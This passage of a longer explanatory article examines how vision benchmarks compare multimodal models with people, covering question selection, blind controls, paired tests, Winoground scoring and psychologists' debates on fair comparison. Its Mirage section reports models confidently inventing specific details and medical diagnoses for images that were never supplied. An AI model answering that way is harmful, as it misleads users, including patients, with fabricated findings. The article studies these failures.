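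Twenty people answered the final questions in their own words and got 93.1% right. They said they were unsure about 63 of the questions, but still got 85.7% of those right. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6% right, give or take 4 points. Claude Opus 5.5 got 44.6%, and most models were below 40%. Astra got only 6.6% right without the pictures, so most of its correct answers depended on them.

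Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by their main cause.

| Type of failure | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misjudging which way a person faces or how large a gap is | 53% |
| Inference about what is not shown | Missing the clue that reveals someone's intention | 41% |
| Reasoning | Having the facts right but drawing the wrong conclusion | 5% |

This result is surprising for a test whose makers rejected questions that people could settle by looking more closely. It suggests that the models often fail before they get to the inference the question was meant to test. But the sorting is uncertain, because another model, Claude Opus 5, did it from the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer, without looking at the pictures. If a model says a musician could touch the conductor, we can't tell from the text alone whether it misjudged the distance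 or the length of an arm.

Another experiment by the team gives better evidence that the models miss visible details. On 388 of the questions, the team let some models use software tools, for instance to crop and enlarge parts of a picture. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%, the best result. Across four combinations of model and tools, the number of wrong answers fell from 944 to 759. The models made fewer mistakes about who or what was in the picture and missed fewer clues. But enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth, and the models still confused things that overlap in the picture with things that are lined up in space 101 times with tools, compared with 102 times without them.

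The way a model receives a video also affects its score. Astra and many other models get a series of still frames instead of the video itself. Astra's accuracy on the video questions rose by 17.9 points when the team increased the maximum number of frames from 10 to 500. A test with a limit of 10 frames would have shown a much larger gap between the model and people on the same questions.

Some answers marked wrong are not clear failures. One question is whether two more books of a certain size would fit on a shelf, in front of a light blue book and before a separator. Astra's answer was no, because the gap was too narrow. The reference answer is yes, because someone could push the other books upright and to the left to make room. Both answers are sensible, depending on whether the other books may be moved. Guo and colleagues say that scores on the questions about people's feelings and intentions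 measure agreement with the annotators, who may not represent people in general.

### HumanSightBench: five checks and a filter

Su and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, collected 2,876 questions with short answers. The questions cover counting, reading text, charts, colours, shapes, mirror images and line tracing. Each question had to pass five checks.

1. The question is clear. Annotators rewrote it until others understood it the same way, for example on whether to count objects that the edge of the picture cuts off.
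2. It has only one correct answer.
3. The picture alone supports that answer, without outside knowledge.
4. People can solve it. Three adults who had not seen any model's answer each had to get it right within 60 seconds. They could zoom in but not edit the picture.
5. Nobody can work out the answer from the text of the question alone.

After these checks, the team removed questions that models already answered reliably. The paper does not say which models the team used, how reliably they had to answer a question for it to be removed, or how many questions were removed.

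Su and colleagues gave each model three tries at every question and counted the question as solved if at least one try was right. Under this generous rule, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max with 63.9%. For a user who asks only once, Astra's accuracy would be somewhere between 21.9%, if it was right only once on each question it solved, and 65.6%, if it was right all three times.

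The average hides large differences between skills. The table compares Astra with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Skill | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Reading a specified piece of text | 137 | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Line tracing | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Mirror images | 64 | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |

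Astra solved 36 of 131 counting questions (27.5%) with three tries at each, and no other model solved more. Line tracing, a major weakness in January's BabyVision results, looks much less serious here, although only 25 questions test it and the two tests use different pictures. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models used to remove questions, its scores are too low, as ResNet-50's were on ImageNet-A, and the improvement looks larger than it is.

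Some of the counting questions don't look easy for people either. In one, the task is to count the rings in a picture that are exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. To finish within the time limit, a person would have to count nearly two rings a second among rings of other colours, and all three reviewers would have to reach exactly 106. Under the team's own rules, questions with extensive counting should be simplified, rewritten or removed. The models did badly on this picture. Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three tries, and Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16. But a fourth person might well have got it wrong too, though by less.

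Nobody can check this from the published results, because Su and colleagues do not report a human score. The three reviewers' score on the final questions is practically 100% by definition, so it can't serve as a human baseline for the 65.6%. Anyone measuring a baseline would have to give people three tries as well.

### What one-sided selection does to a comparison

An invented example shows how much these selection rules can change a comparison. Suppose someone writes 1,000 questions, half easy for people and half hard. A person gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, for 72.5% overall. A model also gets 72.5% right, but its mistakes are unrelated to what people find hard, and it gives the same answers every time.

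| Questions kept | A new person | The model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| The 491 that three people all answered correctly | 89% | 72.5% |
| The 135 of these that the model got wrong | 89% | 0% |

In the second row, about 429 of the 500 easy questions remain (0.95³ is 86%), but only about 62 of the 500 hard ones do (0.5³ is 12.5%). People's scores rise because most of the remaining questions are easy for them. Two observers who scored the same on the original questions now differ by more than 16 points. The third row adds a filter like ImageNet-A's, which HumanSightBench used in a milder form.

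Humanity's Sixth Sense corresponds to the second row. It required human agreement but does not describe removing questions that models could solve. The gap of almost 40 points between people and GPT-6 Astra is probably too large for this kind of selection alone to explain, but nobody has published the models' scores on the 2,944 rejected questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

These tests all also leave out tasks on which machines have an advantage. Guo et al. and Su et al. rejected questions that require special knowledge, which would exclude naming a breed of dog or a species of snake. Multimodal models may well beat most people at such questions, as networks trained on ImageNet already did. A test made only of them would be just as one-sided, in the models' favor.

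The same skill can look strong or weak depending on how the pictures were selected. In *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 counted objects correctly in 94.2% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, solved only 27.5% of the counting questions in HumanSightBench, with three tries at each. For VisRes Bench, the researchers searched the web for phrases such as "five white dogs" and kept a picture only if another model's count matched the number in the phrase. The objects in those pictures were probably easy for machines to count, whereas Su and colleagues removed such pictures from HumanSightBench. Neither score measures how often a model will miscount the boxes on a shop shelf.

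The choice of wrong answers can also bias a multiple-choice test. In the simplest part of VisRes Bench, a photograph has a piece missing or is partly covered, and the model has to pick the right completion from four options. GPT-5 got 31.1% right and Gemini 2.5 got 33.3%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing, while people got 90.4%. But in the missing-piece tasks, the wrong options were the three pieces that a vision network rated most similar to the right one. These pieces are the most likely to confuse a model that represents pictures the way that network does, and people may notice differences that the network's ratings don't reflect.

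The failures are still real. Gemini 3 Pro swapped the bins, and GPT-6 Astra misread a five-letter word three times in a row. Su and colleagues describe their scores as a diagnosis of the questions they kept, not an estimate of how often models make mistakes in everyday use. But the tests show that expert-level scores on MMMU don't mean a model can be trusted with every visual task a child can do.

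### How fast the scores are rising

Guo and colleagues tested several versions of the same models on the same questions, so their results are a fair measure of recent progress. Each score in the table has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points.

| Models | Earlier version | Later version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.2% | 46.6% | 15.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 30.5% | 44.6% | 14.1 |
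| Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 | 24.5% | 37.4% | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 31.9% | 41.6% | 9.7 |

About three more gains as large as the first two would bring GPT-6 Astra close to the human score of 93.1%. But progress has been uneven. GPT-6 Sol scored only 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Luna. The remaining questions may also be harder than those the newer models can now answer.

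Scores on other tests have risen just as fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported a rise from 28% to 80% in about ten months on its furniture assembly test. A claim that models can't do some everyday visual task may therefore be out of date within a year, so it should always name the model and the date.

OpenAI reported another large gain in November 2026, when it brought GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT. The new model scored 71.7% on image understanding, up from 47.4% for GPT-6, which it replaced. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبن إيه آي» تطلق «GPT-6.2» لتحسين فهم الصور وتنفيذ التعليمات المعقدة*, these figures come from the company's own tests. The newspaper describes the test only as one of image understanding. Without knowing which pictures and questions it contains, readers can't tell whether 71.7% is close to what people would score or far below it.

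The claim of a large improvement is plausible, because the new chat model is a version of GPT-6.2 Sol, and the Sol models had already gained 15 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense between versions 6 and 6.1. It is less clear whether users will notice. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now*, a reporter gave GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 the same holiday photographs. Both recognised the Portuguese town of Cascais from its paving. Both also mistook a rock arch in Biarritz, France, for one in Portugal, though GPT-6.2 mentioned the French coast as an alternative. Both understood the joke in a sign asking visitors to a Whitby church to stop asking staff where Dracula's grave is. The reporter found the new model no more useful for identifying places.

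These few photographs are anecdotes and can't contradict a measured gain of 24 points. Both impressions could be right if OpenAI's test consists mainly of questions that were difficult for the old model. The new model could then score much higher on the test and still give much the same answers about ordinary holiday pictures, most of which the old model could already interpret.

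## Questions that can be answered without the picture

A multimodal model can sometimes find or guess the correct answer to a question about a picture from the question's wording alone. To measure how often this happens, researchers run a blind control, in which the model gets the question but not the image. Models have scored surprisingly well without the image, even on tests of medical images. A high blind score shows that a test measures vision poorly, but doesn't show that the model ignores pictures when it has them. Some researchers have therefore built tests from pairs of similar pictures that require different answers to the same question.

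### What colour is the banana?

Suppose a test asks "What colour is the banana?" about 100 photographs, 90 of yellow bananas and 10 of green ones. Model A ignores the photographs and always answers "yellow". Model B uses the photographs and answers correctly for all the yellow bananas and eight of the green ones. Without a photograph, Model B also answers "yellow".

| | With photographs | Without photographs | Green bananas only, with photographs |
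|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Model B | 98% | 90% | 80% |

The blind control shows that a model can score 90% on this test without seeing the photographs. But it can't distinguish A from B, because both get the same score without them. Even with the photographs, their scores differ by only eight points, because only ten of the questions require looking at the picture.

Typical answers are only one kind of language shortcut. In a multiple-choice test, the right option may stand out because it is longer or more precise than the others. A model may also have seen the question and its answer during training, since most benchmarks are public and developers train on large amounts of web text.

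*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found questions in popular benchmarks that can be answered without the picture. One question contained its own answer, asking for the shape of "the round dirt circle". Another asked for the capital of Nebraska, which a model can answer without a map. The researchers gave the questions from six benchmarks to 22 language models without the pictures. Google's Gemini Pro got 42.9% right on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, where guessing gives 22.1%. The version of Gemini Pro that could see the pictures got only 44.4%.

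They also tested multimodal models with and without the pictures. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4V on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Without pictures | With pictures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college subjects) | 22.1% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 8.5 points |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 23.8% | 62.5% | 75.3% | 12.8 points |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 24.2% | 68.2% | 81.4% | 13.2 points |
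| SEED (mostly everyday scenes) | 24.3% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 43.2 points |

Pictures raised GPT-4V's score on SEED from near chance to more than 70%, so the model could use them. The small gain from pictures on MMMU is therefore due more to MMMU's questions than to the model's vision.

The evidence for leaked questions is weaker. The multimodal model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without pictures, while the language model it was built from scored 25.7%. The researchers attribute this 17.9-point difference to test questions in the multimodal training data. But the language model's score rose to 35.1% when they first showed it two worked examples, which made it less likely to refuse or to answer in the wrong format. About half the difference may therefore not be due to leaks.

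To build a better test, the researchers collected 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks and had eight language models answer them without pictures. They kept the 11,607 questions that at most two models got right, and three experts then picked 1,500 of these for a new benchmark, MMStar. Language models without pictures score close to chance on it. This is partly guaranteed for the eight models used in the filter, but others also did barely better than guessing, such as the small Qwen1.5-1.8B, which scored 26.4%. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with high-resolution pictures.

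### Diagnoses from images that nobody supplied

A reliable model should point out when the image it is asked about is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, all the models gave such answers more than 60% of the time.

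The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading "BYR 3342". When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

These rates depend on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to base answers on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In the companies' own chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, but a line claiming there was one attachment largely removed this advantage.

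The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely stated there was one attachment. A normal result and no diagnosis were both among the most common outcomes, but diseases were more common in total, and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment. The false statement makes this a harsh test, but something similar could happen in practice if an upload fails and the software reports an attachment anyway.

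*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates in a larger test. On 19,004 samples from ten subject areas, 14 models answered confidently without relevant visual evidence 57.3% to 75.0% of the time. The team used a CLIP model to measure how well parts of the image matched the question, and withheld the answer if the match was poor. This method alone reduced the rate to 7.5%. It can catch a blank or unrelated image, but can't guarantee that a model uses a relevant image.

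### Blind scores on medical tests

Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models without images on six benchmarks, three of them medical. The models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The table gives GPT-5.1's results on three of the benchmarks. Its last column covers only the questions that remained after a filter described below.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Without images | With images | With images, after filtering |
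|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images is a somewhat misleading measure because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 70% on yes/no questions with images and guesses at random without them keeps about 71% of its accuracy. GPT-5.1 also kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, but only 57% if the 20% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores.

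The paper also claims that every model's accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy it gained from them, but its own counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit. The model answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of almost 37 points.

ReXVQA is a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the questions and their answers. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and options, which the radiologists had no opportunity to study. The result doesn't show that other models use the same patterns, but it means that outscoring radiologists on ReXVQA is not evidence of reading X-rays better than they do.

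The wording of a blind control also affects scores. GPT-5.1 mostly scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. The researchers suggest that the model uses more of the hidden patterns when it behaves as if it had an image, though they did not examine its inner workings. Whatever the cause, a blind control that asks for a guess may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without images.

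To clean up existing benchmarks, the team removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images. Only 23% to 26% of the questions remained, but much of this reduction would have happened by chance. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The filter therefore also discards many questions that require the image.

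Scores fell on the remaining questions, partly because the filter had selected questions that these models found hard. The fall on MicroVQA is still notable because the three models, when given the images, got between 15% and 23% of its remaining questions right, roughly what they would get by guessing.

### What a blind score proves

Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images". In the banana example, model B keeps 92% of its accuracy without photographs even though it uses every photograph it gets. The accuracy gained from photographs is a better measure than the share kept without them, but it can also understate how much visual information a model uses if most answers are easy to guess.

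In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the gain ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten subject areas. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

The paper also explains how models might learn to ignore images. If the text of the training questions nearly always predicts the answer, a model that ignores the image makes barely more errors than one that uses it. Training on more questions of the same kind won't correct this. When the image is missing, such a model fills in the most likely image for the question and answers about that image.

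*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a single answer doesn't reveal whether the model used the image, so researchers compare it with the answer the model gives without the image. Even if the two answers agree, the model may have used the image. For example, a model that says a banana is yellow both times may have seen the color in the first case and guessed it in the second.

Humanity's Sixth Sense shows that a visual test can leave little room for guessing. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. Models have to answer in their own words instead of choosing from options. Guo and colleagues report that Astra got only 4 of the 522 questions right in all three blind attempts. Most of its blind successes were on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it.

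However, a low blind score does not prove that a model sees details. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on several benchmarks, mainly POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in a picture. With the pictures, the models got 94% to 98% right. Without them, accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so POPE passes the blind control. But when the team blacked out three quarters of each picture, the models still got 76% to 81% right.

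The researchers then took pictures that did contain the object and changed only that object. The table shows how often the models still answered that it was there.

| Change to the picture | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| None | 93% to 99% |
| Object blacked out along its outline | 67% to 94% |
| Black box over the object | 44% to 84% |
| Object replaced with a different one | 27% to 63% |

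A "yes" can be reasonable when the object is blacked out, because its outline or surroundings may still identify it. People use such clues too, though Lan and colleagues did not test people on the altered pictures. The last row is more worrying. When something else has replaced a baseball glove in the picture, the right answer is "no", but the best of the six models tested on such pictures still said "yes" 27% of the time. Some of these models are small or old, so the rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. The results do show that a model can depend on the image and still miss the object the question is about.

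### Pairs of pictures with opposite answers

In a paired test, the tester asks the same question about two pictures that require different answers, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. If every yellow banana were paired with a green one, model A would get half the individual questions right but none of the pairs. Model B would get 80% of the pairs right. A model that guessed randomly between "yellow" and "green" would get 25% of the pairs right.

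MMVP and NaturalBench, both from 2024, are two well-known sets of this kind. MMVP uses pairs of pictures that a CLIP model represents in nearly the same way although people can see a clear difference. NaturalBench combines two photographs with two questions, each of which has a different answer for each photograph. It also used models' mistakes to find the photographs. The pairing prevents models from succeeding with one fixed answer, but low scores may still partly reflect the choice of pictures that models find hard.

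### How Winoground is scored

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs captions as well as pictures. Four experts wrote the captions and found the pictures by hand. Each of the 400 examples has two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that recognises plants and a lightbulb but ignores word order can't tell which caption belongs to which picture.

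The model rates how well each caption fits each picture. These ratings are invented:

| | Picture 1: plants around a bulb | Picture 2: bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1: plants surrounding a bulb | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Caption 2: bulb surrounding plants | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Thrush and colleagues calculate three scores from such ratings.

- For the text score, the right caption must get the higher rating for each picture. The model passes here, because 0.60 is higher than 0.55 and 0.45 is higher than 0.40.
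- For the image score, the right picture must get the higher rating for each caption. The model fails, because it rates caption 2 as a better fit for picture 1 (0.55) than for picture 2 (0.45).
- For the group score, the model must pass both of these tests, so it fails here too.

With random ratings, the text score and the image score each require two independent comparisons to be correct, which happens 25% of the time. For the group score, the two correct combinations must receive the two highest of the four ratings. There are six ways to choose two combinations from four, so the chance is one in six, or 16.7%.

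| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

VinVL had the best group score of all the models in the paper, but it was below chance. A model can score below chance on Winoground even if it has learned something about the pictures. If it rates one picture higher for both captions, perhaps because that picture shows the objects more clearly, it always fails the image test, whereas random ratings don't consistently favor one picture and so sometimes pass.

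A low score may also have causes other than difficulty with word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text.

The human baseline is conservative. Online workers saw one picture and one caption at a time, and the share who said the two matched became the human rating. At least ten workers judged each combination. In one example, all ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures, although the experts thought it fitted one better. This tie counted as a failure. Thrush and colleagues expect people would score much higher if they saw both pictures and both captions together.

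### The claim that GPT-4.1 beat people

Models have improved a great deal on Winoground since 2022. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) gives 58.75% as the best earlier group score, which researchers had reached with GPT-4V and specially designed prompts. In the paper's own test, GPT-4.1 scored 69.75%, almost 16 points below the human estimate of 85.5%. The paper also reports 91.38% for GPT-4.1 and describes this as the first result above the human estimate.

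Most of the difference comes from a new scoring rule, under which a model passes if its two ratings for the correct matching add up to more than its two ratings for the wrong one. In the lightbulb example, the correct matching gets 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 and the wrong one gets 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95, so the model passes, although it failed under the old rule. A model that gave random ratings would pass half the time instead of one time in six.

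The researchers note that they can turn a success under the new rule into one under the old rule by training the model further on the matching it rates highest, until its four ratings satisfy the old rule. This training uses no correct answers, but it relies on the fact that each picture belongs to exactly one of the two captions.

One advantage of the new rule is that it can detect ability the old rule missed. SigLIP-B16, a small model similar to CLIP, scored 10.25% under the old rule, which is below chance, but 67% under the new one, where chance is 50%.

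The comparison with people is unfair, however, because the human score of 85.5% comes from the old rule. Every example that people pass under the old rule is also a pass under the new one, so their score could only stay the same or rise. It would rise in the magnifying glass example, because the workers tied on one caption but preferred the right picture for the other, which makes the sum for the correct matching higher. The workers also didn't know that the pictures and captions came in matching pairs, which is the information the new rule uses.

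A rough correction for chance, the one used in kappa, removes GPT-4.1's lead. It lowers the model's score from 91.38% to about 83%. The human score of 85.5% falls less, also to about 83%, because the old rule has a lower chance level. Settling the matter would require scoring the workers' original votes with the new rule, or testing people and models with all four items in view. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may since have passed 85.5% under the old rule too.

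## What a fair test of superhuman vision would require

In the cases so far, changing the pictures, people or viewing conditions often changed whether humans or machines scored higher. Since about 2019, psychologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have argued over which of these choices are fair. Most of them wanted to know whether networks see the way people do, rather than whether they see better. Their arguments apply to both questions, because either comparison is misleading if the conditions favour one side or if a good score comes from something other than the ability being tested.

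### Failures that come from the test conditions

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is how it behaves in a particular test. A baby who keeps dropping toys may seem not to know that unsupported objects fall, but may only have poor control of its hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that floated without support, the babies stared longer, as if surprised.

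Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with machines, and one way is to give a machine human limitations. Some of the changes that make a network misclassify a photograph are too small to alter what an ordinary screen displays, so people viewing it there can't see them. In an experiment he cites, the altered picture had to fool networks whose input first passed through a model of the human retina. The changes that made these networks label a cat as a dog also looked doglike to people, who called the picture a dog when they saw it briefly.

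Researchers can also give people a machine's limitations, for instance by making them choose from the network's list of labels, as Zhou and Firestone did with adversarial images. Or they can let people give several answers, as ImageNet's rules let networks do. One person looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and another "marble", but each might give the other's answer as a second choice.

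The fairness of a test also depends on how people are asked to respond. In *Can you hear me now*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) used distorted voice commands that speech-recognition software recognized but that nobody in an earlier study could transcribe. In five experiments with 100 people each, they gave people easier ways to show what they had heard. People could tell the commands from the same recordings played backwards, complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums. These experiments used sound, but a vision test that requires people to name what they see in their own words could also underestimate what they perceive.

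Firestone accepts that some differences between people and machines are real once researchers have ruled out the likely obstacles. This responds to the objection that a machine's defenders can always find another obstacle to blame, so that no failure ever counts. His example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks stayed at or near chance on such problems. On one problem, a million training examples did not help the networks, while people needed six. Poor eyesight could not explain why the people did better, and the people and networks had the same two answers to choose from.

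For practical claims, testing a system under its real conditions of use matters more than giving it and humans the same limits. A driver-assistance system that misses a cyclist because its camera has low resolution has still failed, even if it would do well with sharper images.

### Three experiments that changed their answer

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) recommends that researchers isolate the property they want to study, match the conditions for humans and machines, and remember that a task may have more than one solution. They should also test whether a result holds for other pictures, and not assume that a machine solves a task the way a person would. The team applied these checks to three experiments.

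In one experiment, people and a ResNet-50 had to tell whether an outline made of straight lines, surrounded by shorter distractor lines, was closed or had a gap. People were right 88.4% of the time, and the network, which was trained on such pictures, was right 99.95% of the time, which would normally count as superhuman. But when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance. People were still right 90.5% of the time when the lines were white instead of black.

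ResNet-50's near-perfect score at telling open outlines from closed ones doesn't reveal what it had learned. To test whether the task requires following the whole outline, Funke and colleagues trained another network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and it still got close to 90% right. The distractors never contained very short segments, so a short segment with a loose end had to belong to an open outline, and the network used this as a shortcut. ResNet-50 evidently used something else, because it did well on pictures where this shortcut failed. Its score also isn't quite comparable with the human score, because people chose between two pictures and the network judged one at a time.

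The second experiment concerned the same-or-different problems in Firestone's example. The networks that had failed on them had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a much deeper network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on 28,000 pictures per problem. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the test, including those about sameness. This result corrected a conclusion about a whole class of networks that had been drawn from a few small ones. Firestone mentions an early version of this work in a footnote as an inefficient, brute-force solution.

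When trained on only 1,000 pictures, the network did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position. Funke and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the network differs from people, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the test and might also find sameness harder without it.

For the third, they revisited a study by Ullman and colleagues, who had cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. A small further reduction often made the object much harder to recognise. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the "recognition gap" is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but 0.14 for machines on the same crops, and Ullman's team concluded that people use features that machines lack.

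But these crops were at the limit of what people could recognise. When Funke and colleagues had a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, its gap was 0.99. In another team's study, people had shown only a small gap on machine-selected crops. So people and the network each have a sharp limit on the crops chosen for them, and the original difference came largely from whose limit the researchers had used. The 0.99 doesn't mean the network's limit is sharper, because it measures one network's confidence, while the human figure measures the share of people who were right.

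### Comparing machines with an idealised person

Researchers can also be unfair to machines by overestimating how well people perform. Buckner (2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*. It has also appeared in animal research, where some experimenters tested children on a familiar adult's lap but tested chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, then attributed the difference in results to intelligence.

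Buckner's main example is the complaint that networks need millions of pictures while a child can learn from one. He points out that a child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets thousands of views of it. People take in about ten to twelve images per second, which adds up to 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences many times during sleep. He thinks tens of thousands of examples would be a fair count. That may be too high, because successive views of a toy are nearly identical and teach less than the same number of separate photographs, but a count of one is clearly too low.

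Buckner also warns against words such as "real" or "genuine" in claims about intelligence or learning, because a critic can tighten the definition each time a machine meets it, until most people would fail too. In an earlier paper, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he noted that researchers had been sceptical of machines' scores but had given little thought to how they selected and scored the human performance used for comparison.

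Several of the human baselines in earlier sections support his point. The 5.1% error on ImageNet came from one person, and HumanSightBench has no independent human score at all. But a careless baseline can also be too low, for instance if distracted online workers stand in for people in general. Testers can avoid both mistakes by measuring people under stated conditions instead of assuming how well they would do.

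### Controlled experiments and benchmark scores

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual error is in the machines' favour. Bowers and colleagues object to the claim that deep networks are the best available models of human vision, a claim that rests largely on how well networks predict people's answers and brain activity. They note that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, even though the two work in completely different ways.

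In one experiment, researchers added a few pixels to photographs so that the pixels' position gave away the category. Networks learned to classify the photographs by the pixels instead of the objects. Another study compared such a network with recordings from monkeys' brains by checking whether pictures that produced similar activity in one also did so in the other. For some positions of the pixels, the network matched the brain recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. A high similarity score can therefore come from a system that doesn't recognise the objects.

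Bowers and colleagues also criticise rankings that reduce many results to one number. One such ranking, Brain-Score, includes Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 data on distorted pictures but averages over all the distortions. This hides where people and networks differ, which the original experiments showed. Results also vary between datasets. One network was in the top ten on one set of recordings from the visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another.

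They recommend controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property of the pictures and see how the answers change. They especially want "severe" tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false.

Among the many replies, Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks often miss what psychologists have found, but recommend pictures and tasks closer to what vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. Linsley and Serre (2023) expect better training data and learning algorithms to fix the problems. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that very flexible models let researchers study human cognition as a whole without neglecting individual findings. A group that includes Schrimpf, one of Brain-Score's developers, defends public benchmarks and complains that the critics offer no alternative models.

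Bowers and colleagues replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023). They say they don't want to abandon deep networks and that older psychological models are an alternative, although many of these can't process photographs and so can't be tested on the benchmarks. They add that networks succeed on same-or-different problems only when the test pictures are similar to the training pictures. This qualifies the second result of Funke and colleagues, who had warned that it might not hold for other sets of pictures.

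A claim of superhuman vision needs evidence from both controlled experiments and random samples of the pictures the system will be used on. A controlled experiment can show why a system fails, but not how often, because its pictures aren't a representative sample. A score on a random sample shows how often the system fails, but may not hold for a different set of pictures if the system relies on a shortcut.

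### Equal accuracy by different means

A recent comparison shows that a single score can hide a lot, even when the test is careful. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models could judge from a 20-second clip if two people already knew each other. It used 96 pairs, half of them strangers. All the pairs were answering the same type of light-hearted question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic offered few clues. About 90 people judged the pairs from transcripts, another 90 or so from the sound alone, and a third group of similar size from the video with sound.

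| | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of people | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
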